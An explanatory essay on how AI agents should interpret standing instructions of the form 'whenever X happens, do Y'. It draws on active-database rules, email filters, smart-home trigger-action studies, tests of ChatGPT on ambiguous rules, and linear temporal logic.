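# How AI Agents Should Interpret Standing Instructions of the Form "Whenever X Happens, Do Y"

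## The parts of a standing instruction

A standing instruction is one that someone gives once and expects to apply every time a certain thing happens. For example, a parent might tell a babysitter to call whenever the child's temperature goes above 39 degrees. People also give standing instructions to software, through email filters and smart-home routines, and more recently to AI agents. These agents are programs built around a language model that can read mail, send messages and operate other software without a person directing each step.

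A user who makes the one-off request "Forward this invoice to Dana" is looking at the invoice. They know who sent it and that Dana is at work this week, and they will probably see within a minute whether the right thing went out. A user who gives the standing instruction "Whenever a client emails an invoice, forward it to Dana" has no invoice in front of them, so they picture a typical one and decide for all of them at once.

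An instruction's setup time is when the user gives it, and a firing time is any later moment when it may apply. Months may pass between the user's decision at setup time and the agent's action at firing time. When the fortieth invoice arrives, the user may be on a plane, Dana may have changed jobs, and the client may have switched to a billing service with an unfamiliar address. The agent may not have heard about any of this, because nobody was thinking about the instruction when it happened.

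A standing instruction applies every time its condition is met, so an instruction that is only delayed is not a standing one. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run a saved prompt once at a chosen time, such as to clean up a piece of code in a week, and then turn the task off. In both cases the user has to decide what the agent should do before knowing what the circumstances will be, but a wrong guess causes only one bad action in a delayed task, while a standing instruction repeats the mistake each time it is triggered.

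The gap also limits what the user has agreed to. When a trigger starts a run in Claude Code, the agent takes the saved prompt as its assignment, but the prompt is "not live user input", as Anthropic puts it, and cannot count as approval for actions during the run. If Dana's mailbox is full and the agent considers forwarding to Dana's private address instead, the user hasn't approved that, because they never considered it when they asked for forwarding weeks ago.

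*Interpreting User Requests in the Context of Natural Language Standing Instructions* (2023) uses the term a little differently, for lasting preferences in a user's profile that a system should consult when the user asks for something. The model first picks out the preferences relevant to the request, or answers "None", and the user's current utterance takes priority over them. That rule is sensible for a conversation, but it doesn't help with the invoice, because the user isn't saying anything when the instruction fires. The newest text the agent has is from the client, who has no authority over the instruction.

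### Taking the sentence apart

The trigger is the occurrence that is supposed to start the action, here the arrival of a client's email with an invoice. A condition is a further fact that must hold when the trigger occurs for the agent to act. The invoice sentence has no condition, though the user could add "if it is for more than $500" or "unless Dana is on leave". Dana's leave is a state that lasts for a time, whereas a trigger like this one is an event that happens at a moment. The action is to forward "it" to Dana, where "it" refers to whatever triggered the instruction.

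Two more parts matter as much, and people often leave them unsaid. The scope is the range of cases the instruction covers. "A client" might or might not include a former client, a prospective one, or a client's bookkeeper writing from another company's address. The end is the point at which the instruction lapses, and the invoice sentence doesn't include one. Presumably the user doesn't want the instruction to continue after Dana leaves the job, but most people wouldn't say so.

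A firing is an occasion on which the agent carries out the instruction. A misfire is a firing that the user would not have wanted, and a missed firing is an occasion on which the agent should have acted but did not. Misfires are usually easier to spot. Dana will notice a stray contract in the inbox, but an invoice missing because the agent failed to act looks the same as one that nobody sent, at least until the client complains about the money.

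### From database rules to plain sentences

Much of this breakdown comes from database research of the 1980s and 1990s, which *Active Database Systems* (Paton and Díaz, 1999) surveys. A traditional database is passive, meaning that it runs a command only when a user or program requests it. The paper gives the example of a railway that wants to add coaches to certain trains if too few seats remain a month ahead. With a passive database, the administrator can write the check into every booking program, which duplicates the rule in many places. Alternatively, a separate program can check the seat count at intervals, but checking too often wastes computing time, and checking too rarely means the railway adds the coach after it has already turned customers away. An active database stores the rule itself and reacts when the data change.

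Such a rule, called an event-condition-action rule, has up to three components. The event is what the rule may respond to, the condition is a test of the context in which the event took place, and the action is the task to carry out if the condition is true. In an air-traffic control example from Paton and Díaz, the event is an update to an aircraft's position. The condition is that some other aircraft is now less than 5,000 units away and was more than 5,000 away before the update. The action is a message to the controller. Checking the condition requires both the old and the new position from the event that triggered the rule, much as carrying out "forward it" requires the particular email that triggered the instruction.

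The survey also describes choices that resemble the unsaid parts of a standing instruction. To settle scope, a designer has to specify whether an event covers every member of a set, a subset (all staff except professors, for instance) or particular members. Systems also differed in when they evaluated the condition relative to the event. A database designer has to make these choices before the rule can run, but someone typing an instruction in English can skip them without noticing.

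Office workers were writing rules of this form for their email by the late 1980s. Mackay, Malone and colleagues (1989), in *How Do Experienced Information Lens Users Use Rules?*, studied 13 people at a corporate research laboratory who used the Information Lens, a prototype system with a form for writing IF-THEN rules. All 13, including those with no computer training, had written rules, between 2 and 35 each and 190 in total. One of them had at first refused to let any rule run on new mail ("Nothing happens automatically- I look, then sort") and had let the inbox grow past 1,100 messages. Before a trip, this person wrote two rules. The first put personally addressed mail into a priority folder, and the second sent everything related to a conference that the user was running to the conference administrator. The user kept both rules after the trip and said they "changed my life". The second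 rule is essentially the same as the invoice instruction, and the user wrote it to handle mail while away.

In the same study, a rule meant to collect mail from several artificial intelligence lists looked for the string "AI" among the recipients, so it also picked up mail to a list called Sailing. Of the rules that deleted messages, 60% tested more than one field, compared with 32% of the rules that moved messages to a folder. Mackay and colleagues suggest that users qualified deletions more carefully because a mistake there would do more harm. The study had only thirteen volunteers in one laboratory, but it is some evidence that people will spell out conditions when they can foresee the harm.

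Email filtering later got an internet standard, a small language that Guenther and Showalter (2008), in *Sieve*, set out. A Sieve script runs at final delivery, when a message goes into the user's mailbox. The invoice instruction might come out like this:

```
if header :contains "Subject" "invoice" {
    redirect "dana@example.com";
}
```

The base language has no variables or loops and cannot start other programs. Guenther and Showalter say this limit is deliberate, so that users cannot write anything more complex, and more dangerous, than a simple mail filter. So the worst the script above can do is easy to work out. It will forward a message titled "Question about your invoice format" and miss a bill titled "October statement".

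The public met the form through IFTTT (short for "if this, then that"), a service on which people link apps and household devices with rules of that form, called trigger-action rules. By September 2015, its users had publicly shared more than 220,000 of them. *Improving Mental Models in IoT End-User Development* (Zancanaro, Gallitto and colleagues, 2022) traces such rules to the event-condition-action rules of databases and notes that several commercial products for the home, including Amazon's Alexa Routines, take a similar approach.

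Most of what people want from these rules has a very simple structure. Blase Ur and colleagues (2014), in *Practical Trigger-Action Programming in the Smart Home*, asked more than 300 paid online workers what they would like a smart home to do, and collected 1,590 answers. Of the behaviors that called for a trigger-action program, 77.9% needed just one trigger and one action. Another 16.9% needed several triggers, and sometimes several actions too, and the remaining 5.2% needed one trigger with several actions, in the breakdown that Zancanaro and colleagues report. (They give these as shares of the whole collection, but some of the 1,590 wishes did not call for a program in the first place.)

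A rule with one trigger and one action, such as "Whenever a client emails an invoice, forward it to Dana," can still be hard to interpret. Rules of this form made up 77.9% of those people wrote, but they were mostly imagining the homes they wrote them for, and the count leaves out any exceptions they would have wanted after living with a rule for a month.

The latest software accepts the instruction as an ordinary sentence. In Google's Home app, "Help me create" turns a typed or spoken description into an automation with starters (Google's word for triggers), conditions and actions. One of its sample requests begins "At 11 pm when someone is home, turn off lights", which contains a trigger, a condition and an action in that order. The user can edit the parts before saving them. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT could schedule tasks. Paying subscribers can now also have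 a prompt run when something happens in Gmail, Slack or GitHub, according to Engadget's *Free accounts can now access ChatGPT's upgraded task scheduling tool*.

### What a language model changes

A language model can interpret a standing instruction when the rule is set up or each time it fires. Google's tool does it at setup. So does the research system in *FARM* (2026), in which language-model agents split a request into a trigger and an action ("stock price rises", "change the color of a smart light"), choose a matching function for each, and fill in the action's fields with data from the trigger. Once the user has saved the result, it is an ordinary trigger-action rule. If the model misread the instruction, it did so only once, and the user could inspect the result.

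In the other arrangement, the model rereads the sentence each time the trigger fires. ChatGPT's event-triggered tasks partly work this way. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, the user describes the event and the action in words, then reviews the Trigger, Condition and Prompt fields. A Gmail trigger can filter by sender or subject, much as the Information Lens did in 1989. But the Prompt field holds text for a model to act on, whereas a database rule has a fixed operation.

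*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) defines an AI agent by its ability to adapt its decisions to the situation, whereas older automation follows a set plan, and attributes agents' greater flexibility to this ability. In the invoice example, a model that reads the whole email can recognize that the October statement is a bill and that the question about invoice formats is not. It also would not mistake the "ai" in "Sailing" for a mention of AI.

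The drawback of relying on a model's judgment is that nobody can read the rule in advance. The Sailing mistake was stupid, but it was the same every time, so a user who saw it once could predict the next one and add a test to prevent it. A model's judgment depends on the wording of the email and whatever else is in the model's context, and because models usually pick their words partly at random, the same email can get a different verdict on a second run. A user who has watched twenty correct firings has decent evidence about the twenty-first if it resembles the others, but much less about the first odd case, which is where they needed the judgment.

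A plain mail filter never faces this, because its design already contains an answer to every question that could come up at firing time. An agent that holds only the sentence has to work the answers out:

1. Has the trigger occurred? A Sieve script runs on delivery, so it cannot overlook a message. An agent has to notice, perhaps in the middle of another job, that the email it has just opened is an invoice from a client.
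2. How many times has it occurred? The filter acts once per message. A client may attach three invoices to one email, or send the same invoice twice with a note saying "in case you missed this".
3. Does this case count? The filter compares strings. The agent may have to decide about a price quote laid out like an invoice, or a payment reminder with last month's invoice attached.
4. Does the instruction still stand? The filter runs until somebody removes it. OpenAI lets monitoring tasks, which check repeatedly for some change, stop at a defined end condition, and that suits a watch on a parcel, which is over when the parcel arrives. Invoices keep coming, and the agent may have read last week that Dana was leaving.
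5. Should the agent ask first? The filter has no way to ask. An agent does, but each question calls back the user whose absence was the point of the instruction, and an agent that is waiting for a reply is not forwarding invoices. In ChatGPT, an action that sends a message may need approval, and the task then pauses until the user gets to it.

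## Events, states and how often a rule should fire

A mail filter acts once per message because each message arrives at a single moment. Many triggers people write last longer. A person can be near a pizza shop for an hour, and a system told "Whenever I'm near a pizza shop, order me a pizza" needs a way to decide how many times to order during that hour.

Most systems find out about the world by checking it at intervals, and at each check a state either holds or doesn't. Write s(t) for "the state holds at check t". An event is then a change between two checks:

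$$e(t) = s(t) \wedge \neg s(t-1)$$

The event occurs at check t if the state holds at t and did not hold at the previous check. "The door opens" is the event that begins the state "the door is open". The air-traffic rule from Paton and Díaz has the same form, since it compares the distance between two aircraft before and after an update.

### Twelve pizzas or one

*How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues, 2019) gives the rule "If I come within 1 mile of a pizza shop, order me a pizza". Zancanaro and colleagues explain that a trigger-action system goes through its rules in cycles, so a state that lasts longer than one cycle can trigger the same rule repeatedly.

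Suppose the system checks the user's location once a minute, and the user walks into the one-mile circle just before a check and stays for 12 minutes. If the system acts on the state of being inside the circle, it orders a pizza at each of the 12 checks. If it acts on the event of entering, it orders only one, at the first check after the user enters. The user's verb, "come within", points to the event. But a rule editor that stores the trigger as "distance to shop is less than 1 mile" records only the state.

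Acting on the event works as long as the signal is clean, but phone locations are noisy. Suppose the user is sitting at the edge of the circle and the 12 readings are in, in, in, out, in, in, out, out, in, in, in, in. The recorded location enters the circle three times although the user never leaves the chair, so the event rule orders three pizzas. The usual fix is a cool-down, a period after each firing during which the rule cannot fire again. The table shows the number of pizzas ordered in each case.

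| Readings over 12 minutes | Acting on the state | Acting on the event | Event with a one-hour cool-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside throughout | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Flickering at the edge | 9 | 3 | 1 |

A cool-down on its own only limits how fast the mistake repeats, so it does not replace the event. A state rule with a one-hour cool-down would also order one pizza within these 12 minutes. But it would order three on a three-hour visit, and someone who lives within a mile of the shop would get a pizza every hour, day and night.

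A cool-down can also block firings that the user wants. If two clients send invoices twenty minutes apart, a one-hour cool-down on the forwarding instruction drops the later invoice. A separate cool-down for each client is better, but it still drops a second invoice that the same client sends ten minutes after the first. The agent doesn't need a timer for invoices, because it can keep a list of the ones it has forwarded. A timer is only a rough way to tell whether two triggers are the same occurrence, and it makes most sense for something like a location signal, where the agent has little else to go on.

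The formula leaves two more cases open. One is the first check, when there is no earlier reading to compare with. If the user writes the pizza rule while inside the circle and the system assumes the earlier reading was "outside", it orders a pizza immediately. Likewise, an agent told "Whenever there's an unpaid invoice in my inbox, forward it to Dana" may find forty old invoices and send Dana all of them. The other case is an event shorter than the checking interval. The readings may miss a user who cycles through the edge of the circle in 50 seconds. Checking more often catches the cyclist but also picks up more of the flicker.

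### Two triggers in one rule

A rule is harder to interpret when it names two occurrences joined by "and". Palekar, Fernandes and Roesner (2019), in *Analysis of the Susceptibility of Smart Home Programming Interfaces*, describe a user who wants an email on days when they get to work on time, and who writes a rule that sends one if they arrive at work and it is 9 am. Arriving is an event, and so is the clock turning nine. When the system checks once a minute, the rule fires only if both happen in the same minute, so a user who arrives at 8:50 gets no email. The user meant one event (arriving) and one state (it is not yet past nine).

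Agents that handle messages will face the same problem with an instruction such as "When the client's invoice and the signed delivery note come in, forward both to Dana". The two emails will almost never arrive together, so the agent has to record the first arrival as a state, such as "the delivery note has arrived", and wait for the other. It is unclear how long it should wait, or whether a delivery note from March can go with an invoice from June.

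Two states joined by "and" cause a different problem. *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming* (Huang and Cakmak, 2015), which drew attention to the distinction between states and events in these rules, gives the example of a rule that switches on the light if someone is in the kitchen and it is dark outside. Readers can picture either a person walking into a dark kitchen or someone already cooking as the sun goes down. Palekar and colleagues add that it is unclear whether such a rule should fire once, when both states have become true, or continuously while both hold, and they recommend avoiding such rules.

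The formula for events clears up part of this. Call the two states a and b. The event "both now hold" occurs if both hold at this check and at least one of them did not hold at the last, which means that at least one of them has just begun:

$$e_{ab}(t) = (e_a(t) \wedge b(t)) \vee (e_b(t) \wedge a(t))$$

So a rule with two states amounts to two rules, each with one event and one state. The user probably wants both for the kitchen light, but for other rules, using both would be a mistake. One of the scenarios in Andrao's doctoral thesis, *Language and Mental Models in Trigger-Action Programming* (2025), is a red light that turns on when someone opens a window at night, to warn of a possible intruder. If the user describes this as "if it's night and a window is open, turn on the red light", a system that follows the formula will also turn on the light at nightfall if the family has left a window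 open.

In January 2019, Palekar and colleagues checked whether eight commercial platforms let users make nine classes of error that earlier research had described. Only two platforms guarded against errors involving pairs of events or pairs of states. Stringify showed an error message when the user tried to save such a rule, and SmartRules offered a form in which the user could not write one. On the other six, including IFTTT, Amazon Alexa and Google Home, users avoided these errors only because the platform lacked the features needed to make them. Those missing features don't limit what a user can ask of an agent that takes instructions in plain English.

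Desolda, Greco and colleagues (2021), in *SENSATION*, tested a stricter interface, in which each rule has exactly one event (under WHEN) and, optionally, one or more states (under WHILE). They analyzed rules that 38 students wrote for four scenarios, using both this tool and an older one that does not separate events from states. A correct rule earned 2 points and a partly correct one earned 1. The students averaged 1.19 with the new tool and 0.98 with the old. The difference came mainly from two scenarios that needed an event and a state together. In one of them, where the windows have to close if rain starts while the user is out, the average rose from 0.34 to 0.70. That is still a poor score out of 2 for people who rated their own knowledge of technology highly.

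Another scenario read "With the alarm on, there must be no open windows". This requirement involves two states, and meeting it means covering both the moment the alarm turns on and the time it stays on. With the old tool, 27 of the 38 students got it partly right, mostly because they forgot one of the two. With the new tool, 23 got it fully right and 15 got it wrong. Many students found the task ambiguous, so these numbers are not very reliable. But people often give instructions of this kind, such as "never leave a client waiting more than a day for an answer", and no single trigger covers them.

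### Actions that last

Actions also differ in how long they last. Huang and Cakmak distinguish instantaneous, extended and sustained actions. An instantaneous action, such as sending an email, is over at once. An extended action, such as brewing a pot of coffee in a machine, takes a while and then finishes by itself. A sustained action, such as turning on a light, creates a state that lasts until someone or something changes it back.

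The harm from repeated firing depends on which of these the action is. If a rule orders pizza, each extra firing orders another one. Turning on a light that is already on changes nothing, so a rule that does this every minute may look fine until someone switches the light off by hand and the system switches it on again a minute later. With an extended action, the agent has to decide what to do if the trigger recurs before the earlier run has finished. For example, an agent that takes twenty minutes to summarize each complaint could end up with several runs editing the same document.

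Sustained actions have the opposite problem, which is that they don't stop. A user writes a rule to turn the lights on at 6 pm and forgets the rule to turn them off at midnight. Palekar and colleagues call this a lack of action reversal, and none of the eight platforms they surveyed did anything to prevent it. They think software can detect the missing rule but can't safely add it, because some users do want the light to stay on. They suggest comparing the rule with those of many other users and, if most people who turn lights on at a fixed time also turn them off, offering the user the missing rule. They also warn that users stop paying attention to prompts if there are too many.

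The wording of a rule sometimes indicates what should happen when a state ends. "While I'm watching a film, dim the lights" suggests that the lights should come back up at the end, but "When I start a film, dim the lights" leaves this unclear. When Andrao had a dozen Italian non-programmers put rules together and explain their choices, "as long as" in particular made them think about the end of the action. One of them worked out that the rule "keep the umbrella open as long as it rains" must follow another rule for opening the umbrella. Even when the wording suggests that the lights should come back up, the agent has to decide how bright to make them. If they were at half strength before the film, turning them fully on would not undo the dimming.

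An AI agent can take sustained actions in places where nobody will see the result. For example, the instruction "Whenever a new contractor signs, give them access to the project folder" calls for a sustained action, but includes no step for removing access when the contract ends. A light left on wastes some electricity until somebody walks past and notices it, whereas the folder stays shared with nobody there to notice.

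### How people read "when" and "if"

Several studies have found that users mostly don't word their instructions carefully enough for an agent to tell from the sentence whether they mean an event or a state.

In two user studies, Huang and Cakmak found that people interpreted the behavior of the same rules inconsistently and made errors when writing a program for a given behavior. They proposed changes to IFTTT's interface, including different conjunctions for events and for states.

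Brackenbury and colleagues then collected ten classes of bugs involving control flow, timing and inaccurate user expectations. They asked 153 people online to predict what ready-made rules would do. Each participant saw rules in one of three formats, with two events, two states, or one event and one state, and half of the rules contained a bug. For most of the ten classes, the bug made the rule's behavior harder to predict. This matters for any product that asks users to approve a finished rule, because people are worst at checking the faulty ones.

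Changing the words helps to some extent. Zancanaro and colleagues gave 30 psychology students six smart-home scenarios, half with rules in the common IF form and half with WHEN for the event and WHILE for the states. The students answered 79% of the questions correctly with WHEN and WHILE and 64% with IF. Half of the students had read an explanation that the system rechecks its rules in cycles. The explanation made no significant difference over all six scenarios (76% against 68%), but it may have helped with the two that contained a bug, either repeated firing or an endless loop. On the buggy rules in IF form, 7 of the 15 students with the explanation answered correctly, compared with 2 of the 15 without it. With groups this small, that result could easily change in a larger study. The students' confidence averaged around 4 out of 5 in every condition, whether they answered 60% or 82% of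 the questions correctly, so they had little sense of when they were misreading a rule.

The most detailed evidence on single words comes from an experiment with 85 Italian non-programmers, which Andrao reports in her thesis and which also appeared as *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible* (Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro, 2025). In the first task, people saw a goal, such as keeping water out of the house, and picked the better of two rules that differed only in the conjunction. They preferred "when" to "if" for events, by 63% to 37% with a plain verb ("it rains") and by 75% to 25% with a verb that marks the beginning ("it starts to rain"). In the second task they saw one rule at a time and had to label its trigger as prolonged or momentary. These are the shares of correct answers:

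| Conjunction | Trigger meant as an event | Trigger meant as a state |
|---|---|---|
| if | 64.0% | 50.0% |
| when | 42.8% | not tested |
| as soon as | 93.8% | not tested |
| while | not tested | 95.1% |
| as long as | not tested | 92.8% |

There were only two possible answers, so participants did worse on "when" than they would have by guessing. They preferred the word for events, but usually took "when it rains" to mean a lasting state. In Andrao's smaller study, participants built the rules themselves and used "when" 29 times for events and 31 times for states. One participant first explained that "when" means as soon as someone starts talking, and later that "when it rains" means something drawn out in time.

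The experiment was in Italian, although researchers have made similar observations about "when" and "if" in Spanish and English. The labelling task also used only the plain present tense, so it doesn't show how people would label "when it starts to rain", and the first task suggests that the verb makes a real difference. For an agent, "when" and "if" are poor evidence of what the user meant, whereas "as soon as", "while" and "starts to" are good evidence.

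### What "whenever" counts

The five conjunctions in these experiments did not include "whenever", the word that most plainly makes an instruction a standing one. Linguists and philosophers have studied "whenever" together with words like "always", "usually" and "seldom". The classic treatment is David Lewis's 1975 paper "Adverbs of Quantification".

Lewis argued that words like "usually" and "seldom" count cases. A case is one way of filling in everything that the sentence leaves open, which may include a time but also people and things. He showed that counting moments or stretches of time doesn't work in general. Riders on a busy line may seldom find seats even though there are plenty of free seats for 22 hours out of 24, because most of the riders travel in the other two. And a quadratic equation usually has two different solutions, though no equation has them at some times and not at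 others. An "if" or "whenever" clause narrows down which cases count.

The instruction "Whenever a client emails an invoice, forward it to Dana" covers every combination of client, email and invoice in which that client sent that invoice in that email. Each combination is a case, so three invoices attached to one email make three cases. The pizza rule doesn't name a particular shop, so a user who walks into a neighborhood with five pizza shops creates five cases. A system that tracks each shop separately would order five pizzas, even though it acts only on events and has a clean signal. It would order one if it instead tracked the single state "some pizza shop is within a mile".

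Lewis was analyzing descriptions, and the truth of a description with "whenever" seldom depends on how finely one divides up the cases. Suppose a client sent three invoices in one email and the office replied with one thank-you note. It is true that whenever the client sent an invoice, the office thanked the client, because the one note covers all three. But an agent with the instruction "Whenever a client sends an invoice, thank them" has to decide whether to write one note or three. Lewis's theory requires the agent to leave no case out, but it doesn't determine whether one action can cover several cases.

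The grammar of a rule also doesn't settle when two cases are the same. If a client resends an invoice, the agent receives a new email containing an old invoice. It will forward the invoice again if it counts emails but not if it counts invoices, and both readings fit the grammar. Dana, who has to pay the invoice once, would prefer that the agent count invoices, but the agent can only know that if it knows what Dana does with them. In the pizza example, meals are presumably what matters, and the user didn't mention meals.

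### What ChatGPT did with ambiguous rules

Older software interpreted the user's conjunctions literally. Andrao describes an early test of RuleBot, a chatbot that identified triggers by looking for "if", "when" and "while". Ten people wrote rules with it, and 20 of the 40 rules contained a mix-up between an event and a state. A large language model can also use the rest of the sentence and background knowledge about rain and windows, so it should probably do better.

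Andrao, Morra and colleagues (2024) tested this in *This Sounds Unclear*, using the November 2023 version of ChatGPT-4. Sixteen people watched short silent videos of a smart home and wrote 199 instructions for it. The researchers took the 34 that were ambiguous but mentioned the state, the event and the action, and asked ChatGPT-4 to turn each into Python code, with a list of the available sensors and devices. They judged 32 of the programs correct. In the other two, the model left out a condition in one and missed the word "quickly" in the other, which was for a rule about a temperature that "quickly rises to 26 degrees".

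They then asked ChatGPT-4 to list the ambiguities in the same instructions, and it found 237. Its own code had fully resolved 28% of these, partly resolved 5% and left 67% unresolved. It did best on vague or odd wording, where it resolved 31 of 55. It left 66 of the 83 ambiguities about the outcome of a rule unresolved. These included how long a light by the dog's kennel should stay on and whether two conditions had to hold at the same time. Other ambiguities on the list concerned how often to check a state.

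The 67% figure is less serious than it sounds. Seven ambiguities per instruction is a lot, and some were trivial, such as a remark that motorized curtains might waste energy if someone kept turning the television on and off. But ambiguities about when an action ends and how often to check determine whether an agent orders one pizza or twelve, and code can pass as correct even if it resolves them differently from what the user wants.

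Andrao's thesis also reports a later, harder test, run in June and July 2024 with ChatGPT-4o. Fourteen people with intellectual disabilities watched eight videos and gave instructions in their own words. Of their 127 instructions, 56 had the form of a rule, for example "In the morning bathroom light off in the evening bathroom light on". Three outsiders who had not seen the videos wrote down what they took each rule to mean. All three agreed on 17 rules, only two agreed on 27, and all three differed on the remaining 12.

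ChatGPT-4o recognized the intent, as the judges had determined it, in 27 of the 56 rules (48%). Oddly, it got only 6 of the 17 that all the judges agreed on, but 17 of the 27 on which one judge dissented. It also did worse on rules that spelled out the state, the event and the action (4 of 18) than on rules that left something out (23 of 38), probably because a complete rule has more parts that the code can drop. A stricter test was whether the interpretation matched everything in the original video. By the counts in the thesis, ChatGPT-4o passed this test for 7 rules and the judges for 14 each on average, so the rules were hard for people too, though the model did clearly worse.

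The researchers rated 37 of the 56 programs as workable in practice, but found only 25 properly structured. A frequent fault was that the program never ended the action, so a heater, for example, would stay on after the cold had passed. Palekar and colleagues describe the same omission in rules that people write for themselves. *Do Ambiguous Prompts Lead to Risky Behavior?* (Andrao, Morra and Schiavo, 2026) re-examines the 19 programs with practical errors and reports that 6 of the 56 programs were dangerous. Five of them responded to fire or smoke by opening all the doors and windows, which can help a fire spread. The sixth came from a rule about waiting until the bathroom is free. The model wrote a program that locked the bathroom door, which could have trapped someone.

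Both models are now several generations old, so these success rates shouldn't be taken as estimates for current agents. The prompts also told the model to output only the code, so it couldn't ask questions. When the researchers did have ChatGPT-4o write questions about the 56 rules, it produced 730, or about 13 per rule. For the 29 rules it had misunderstood, only 15% of its questions were about the part it had got wrong. One useful question was whether a light that turns on when someone goes to the bathroom should turn off again afterward, but the user would have had to find it among a dozen others.

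Asking the user for examples may work better. In *How Humans Communicate Programming Tasks in Natural Language* (Pickering, Williams and colleagues, 2025), people explained small computing tasks, such as adding up the positive numbers in a list, to another person or to a language model. Asking the explainers for sample inputs and outputs often improved understanding, and letting the receiver ask for clarification helped less. Those tasks involved no triggers, so applying the result to standing instructions is a guess. Still, most people could answer "If you spend three hours near the shop, how many pizzas do you want?" without knowing the distinction between events and states.

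## Turning the sentence into a formal rule

Once the user's meaning is clear, the agent has to store the instruction in some form until the trigger occurs. It can have a model turn the sentence into a rule at setup, which an ordinary program then checks, or it can keep the sentence and have the model reread it each time the trigger fires.

A translated rule is predictable and takes almost no computation to run, but it can use only the fields that the program can test. "A client" may become a list of addresses. If that list was made in January, the rule will miss invoices from a client who signs up in March, and there will be no error message because the program is working correctly.

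A model that rereads the sentence can recognize the new client. But rereading takes a model call for every email, so a user with 200 emails a day pays for 200 calls to find perhaps two invoices. That makes small, cheap models attractive. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (2026) tested some of these in a working home system on direct requests, 77 possible and 39 impossible. Qwen3.5-2B sent commands to real devices for two thirds of the impossible requests. The larger Qwen3.5-4B did nothing for 56 of the 77 possible ones, though it got 20 of the other 21 right. The two models' overall scores were almost the same. With a standing instruction, the 2B model's tendency to act would cause misfires, and the 4B model's tendency to do nothing would cause missed firings.

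In a hybrid, code detects the trigger and a model judges the case. In the invoice example, the code could check every incoming email and pass on only those with an attachment or an amount of money in them, so the model has to read only a few a day. The weak point is the code's test, because an invoice that arrives as a bare link never reaches the model. The test should therefore be broad, even if most of the emails it passes are not invoices.

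### Always and eventually

Linear temporal logic is a notation for stating how a system must behave over time, and engineers use it widely to verify hardware and software. It treats a system's history as an endless series of steps. For a statement p that is true or false at each step, **G** p ("always") means p is true now and at every later step, and **F** p ("eventually") means p is true now or at some later step.

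Let a stand for "an invoice arrives" and f for "the agent forwards an invoice to Dana". The instruction becomes:

$$\mathbf{G}(a \rightarrow \mathbf{F} f)$$

In words, the formula is "always, if an invoice arrives, then eventually the agent forwards it." But nothing in the formula corresponds to "it," because the letters don't identify any particular invoice. If three invoices arrive on Monday and the agent forwards only one of them, on Tuesday, the formula is still true. To fix this, the translator needs a separate copy of the formula for each invoice $i$, with its own letters $a_i$ and $f_i$.

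The formula also has no deadline. An agent that has held an invoice for a year without forwarding it has not violated the formula, because it could still forward the invoice tomorrow. Logicians call this kind of requirement a liveness property, and no finite record can show that a system has violated it. "Never forward a contract" is a safety property, so any violation happens at a definite moment, when a monitoring program can detect it.

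A deadline turns the invoice instruction into a safety property. Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AutoTap*, write deadlines with the operator **W**, "weakly until". The formula p **W** q means that p stays true until q happens, or forever if q never does. If $r_i$ means that invoice i arrived within the past 24 hours, the formula

$$\mathbf{G}(a_i \rightarrow (r_i \;\mathbf{W}\; f_i))$$

requires the agent to forward the invoice before $r_i$ turns false, that is, within a day. The index matters here too. If r meant only that some invoice had arrived in the past 24 hours, each new invoice would restart the clock, and an office that gets several a day would never be late with any of them.

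Nothing so far stops the agent from forwarding an invoice twice or sending Dana the whole inbox. Preventing each of these requires another formula. The one for duplicates could be $\mathbf{G}(f_i \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{G}\,\neg f_i)$, where **X** means "at the next step". Under this formula, once the agent has forwarded invoice i, it never forwards it again.

An exception goes in front of the arrow, and an end can take the place of the outer "always". With l for "Dana is on leave" and d for "Dana has left the job", the rule becomes:

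$$\big((a_i \wedge \neg l) \rightarrow (r_i \;\mathbf{W}\; f_i)\big) \;\mathbf{W}\; d$$

Even this formula is probably not what the user wants. Under it, the agent never has to forward invoices that arrive during Dana's leave, although Dana would presumably like to find them on returning. And an invoice that arrives an hour before Dana quits still has to go to Dana within the day. The logic can express the deadline, the exception and the end of the rule, but the user's sentence specifies none of them. Something outside the formula also has to decide whether an email is an invoice.

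Formulas are also easy to get slightly wrong, and a human reader who sees what was meant may well miss the error. *From Ideal to Real* (2026) writes smart-home rules as "always" formulas, including one for turning on the heater if it is cold and people are at home or asleep. The printed formula has "home or asleep and cold", with no brackets around "home or asleep". By the usual convention, "and" binds more tightly than "or", so the heater has to be on whenever the house is in home mode, regardless of the temperature. The air conditioner formula is missing the same brackets, so both would run whenever the house is in home mode.

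### From a wish to a set of rules

People who write rules by hand tend to include too few triggers. *Automatic Trigger Generation for Rule-based Smart Homes* (Nandi and Ernst, 2016) examined 96 user-written rules for openHAB, an open-source home-automation platform, and found that 77 lacked a necessary trigger. One rule turns on the Christmas lamps when the household wakes up, provided that it isn't away. If the family comes home in the afternoon, already awake, the lamps stay off. The paper's tool, TrigGen, finds such gaps by examining a rule's action. If the action checks a device's state before changing it, a change in that state should usually trigger the rule too. This method treats the action as evidence of what the user wanted, but some families may want the lamps to come on only in the morning.

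With AutoTap, users don't write rules at all. They state what should always or never be true, and the program works out the rules. To learn what people would state, Zhang and colleagues had 71 owners of smart devices write ten such statements each, and nearly all of them fit seven templates. For a user who wants to keep the rain out, the process goes like this:

1. The user fills in a template by clicking: the window should always be closed while it is raining.
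2. AutoTap translates this into a formula, **G**(raining → window closed).
3. It builds a map of every combination of rain and window, with arrows for the events that lead from one to another. Two arrows lead into the forbidden combination of rain and an open window. One is the rain starting while the window is open, and the other is somebody opening the window while it rains.
4. For each of these arrows it writes a rule that undoes the damage at once. The event becomes the trigger, the state just before it becomes the condition, and the action has to be something a device can do. AutoTap can't stop the rain, so both rules close the window.

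The map in step 3 is a Büchi automaton, a graph that accepts exactly the infinite histories in which the system violates the formula. The method works for safety properties because nothing that happens later can undo a violation. Every bad history must therefore cross from the part of the graph where no violation has occurred into the part where one has, and no good history does. Cutting all these crossings removes all the bad histories and no good ones. Keeping the good ones matters because a rule that kept the window shut in all weather would also satisfy the formula, but it would rule out good histories too.

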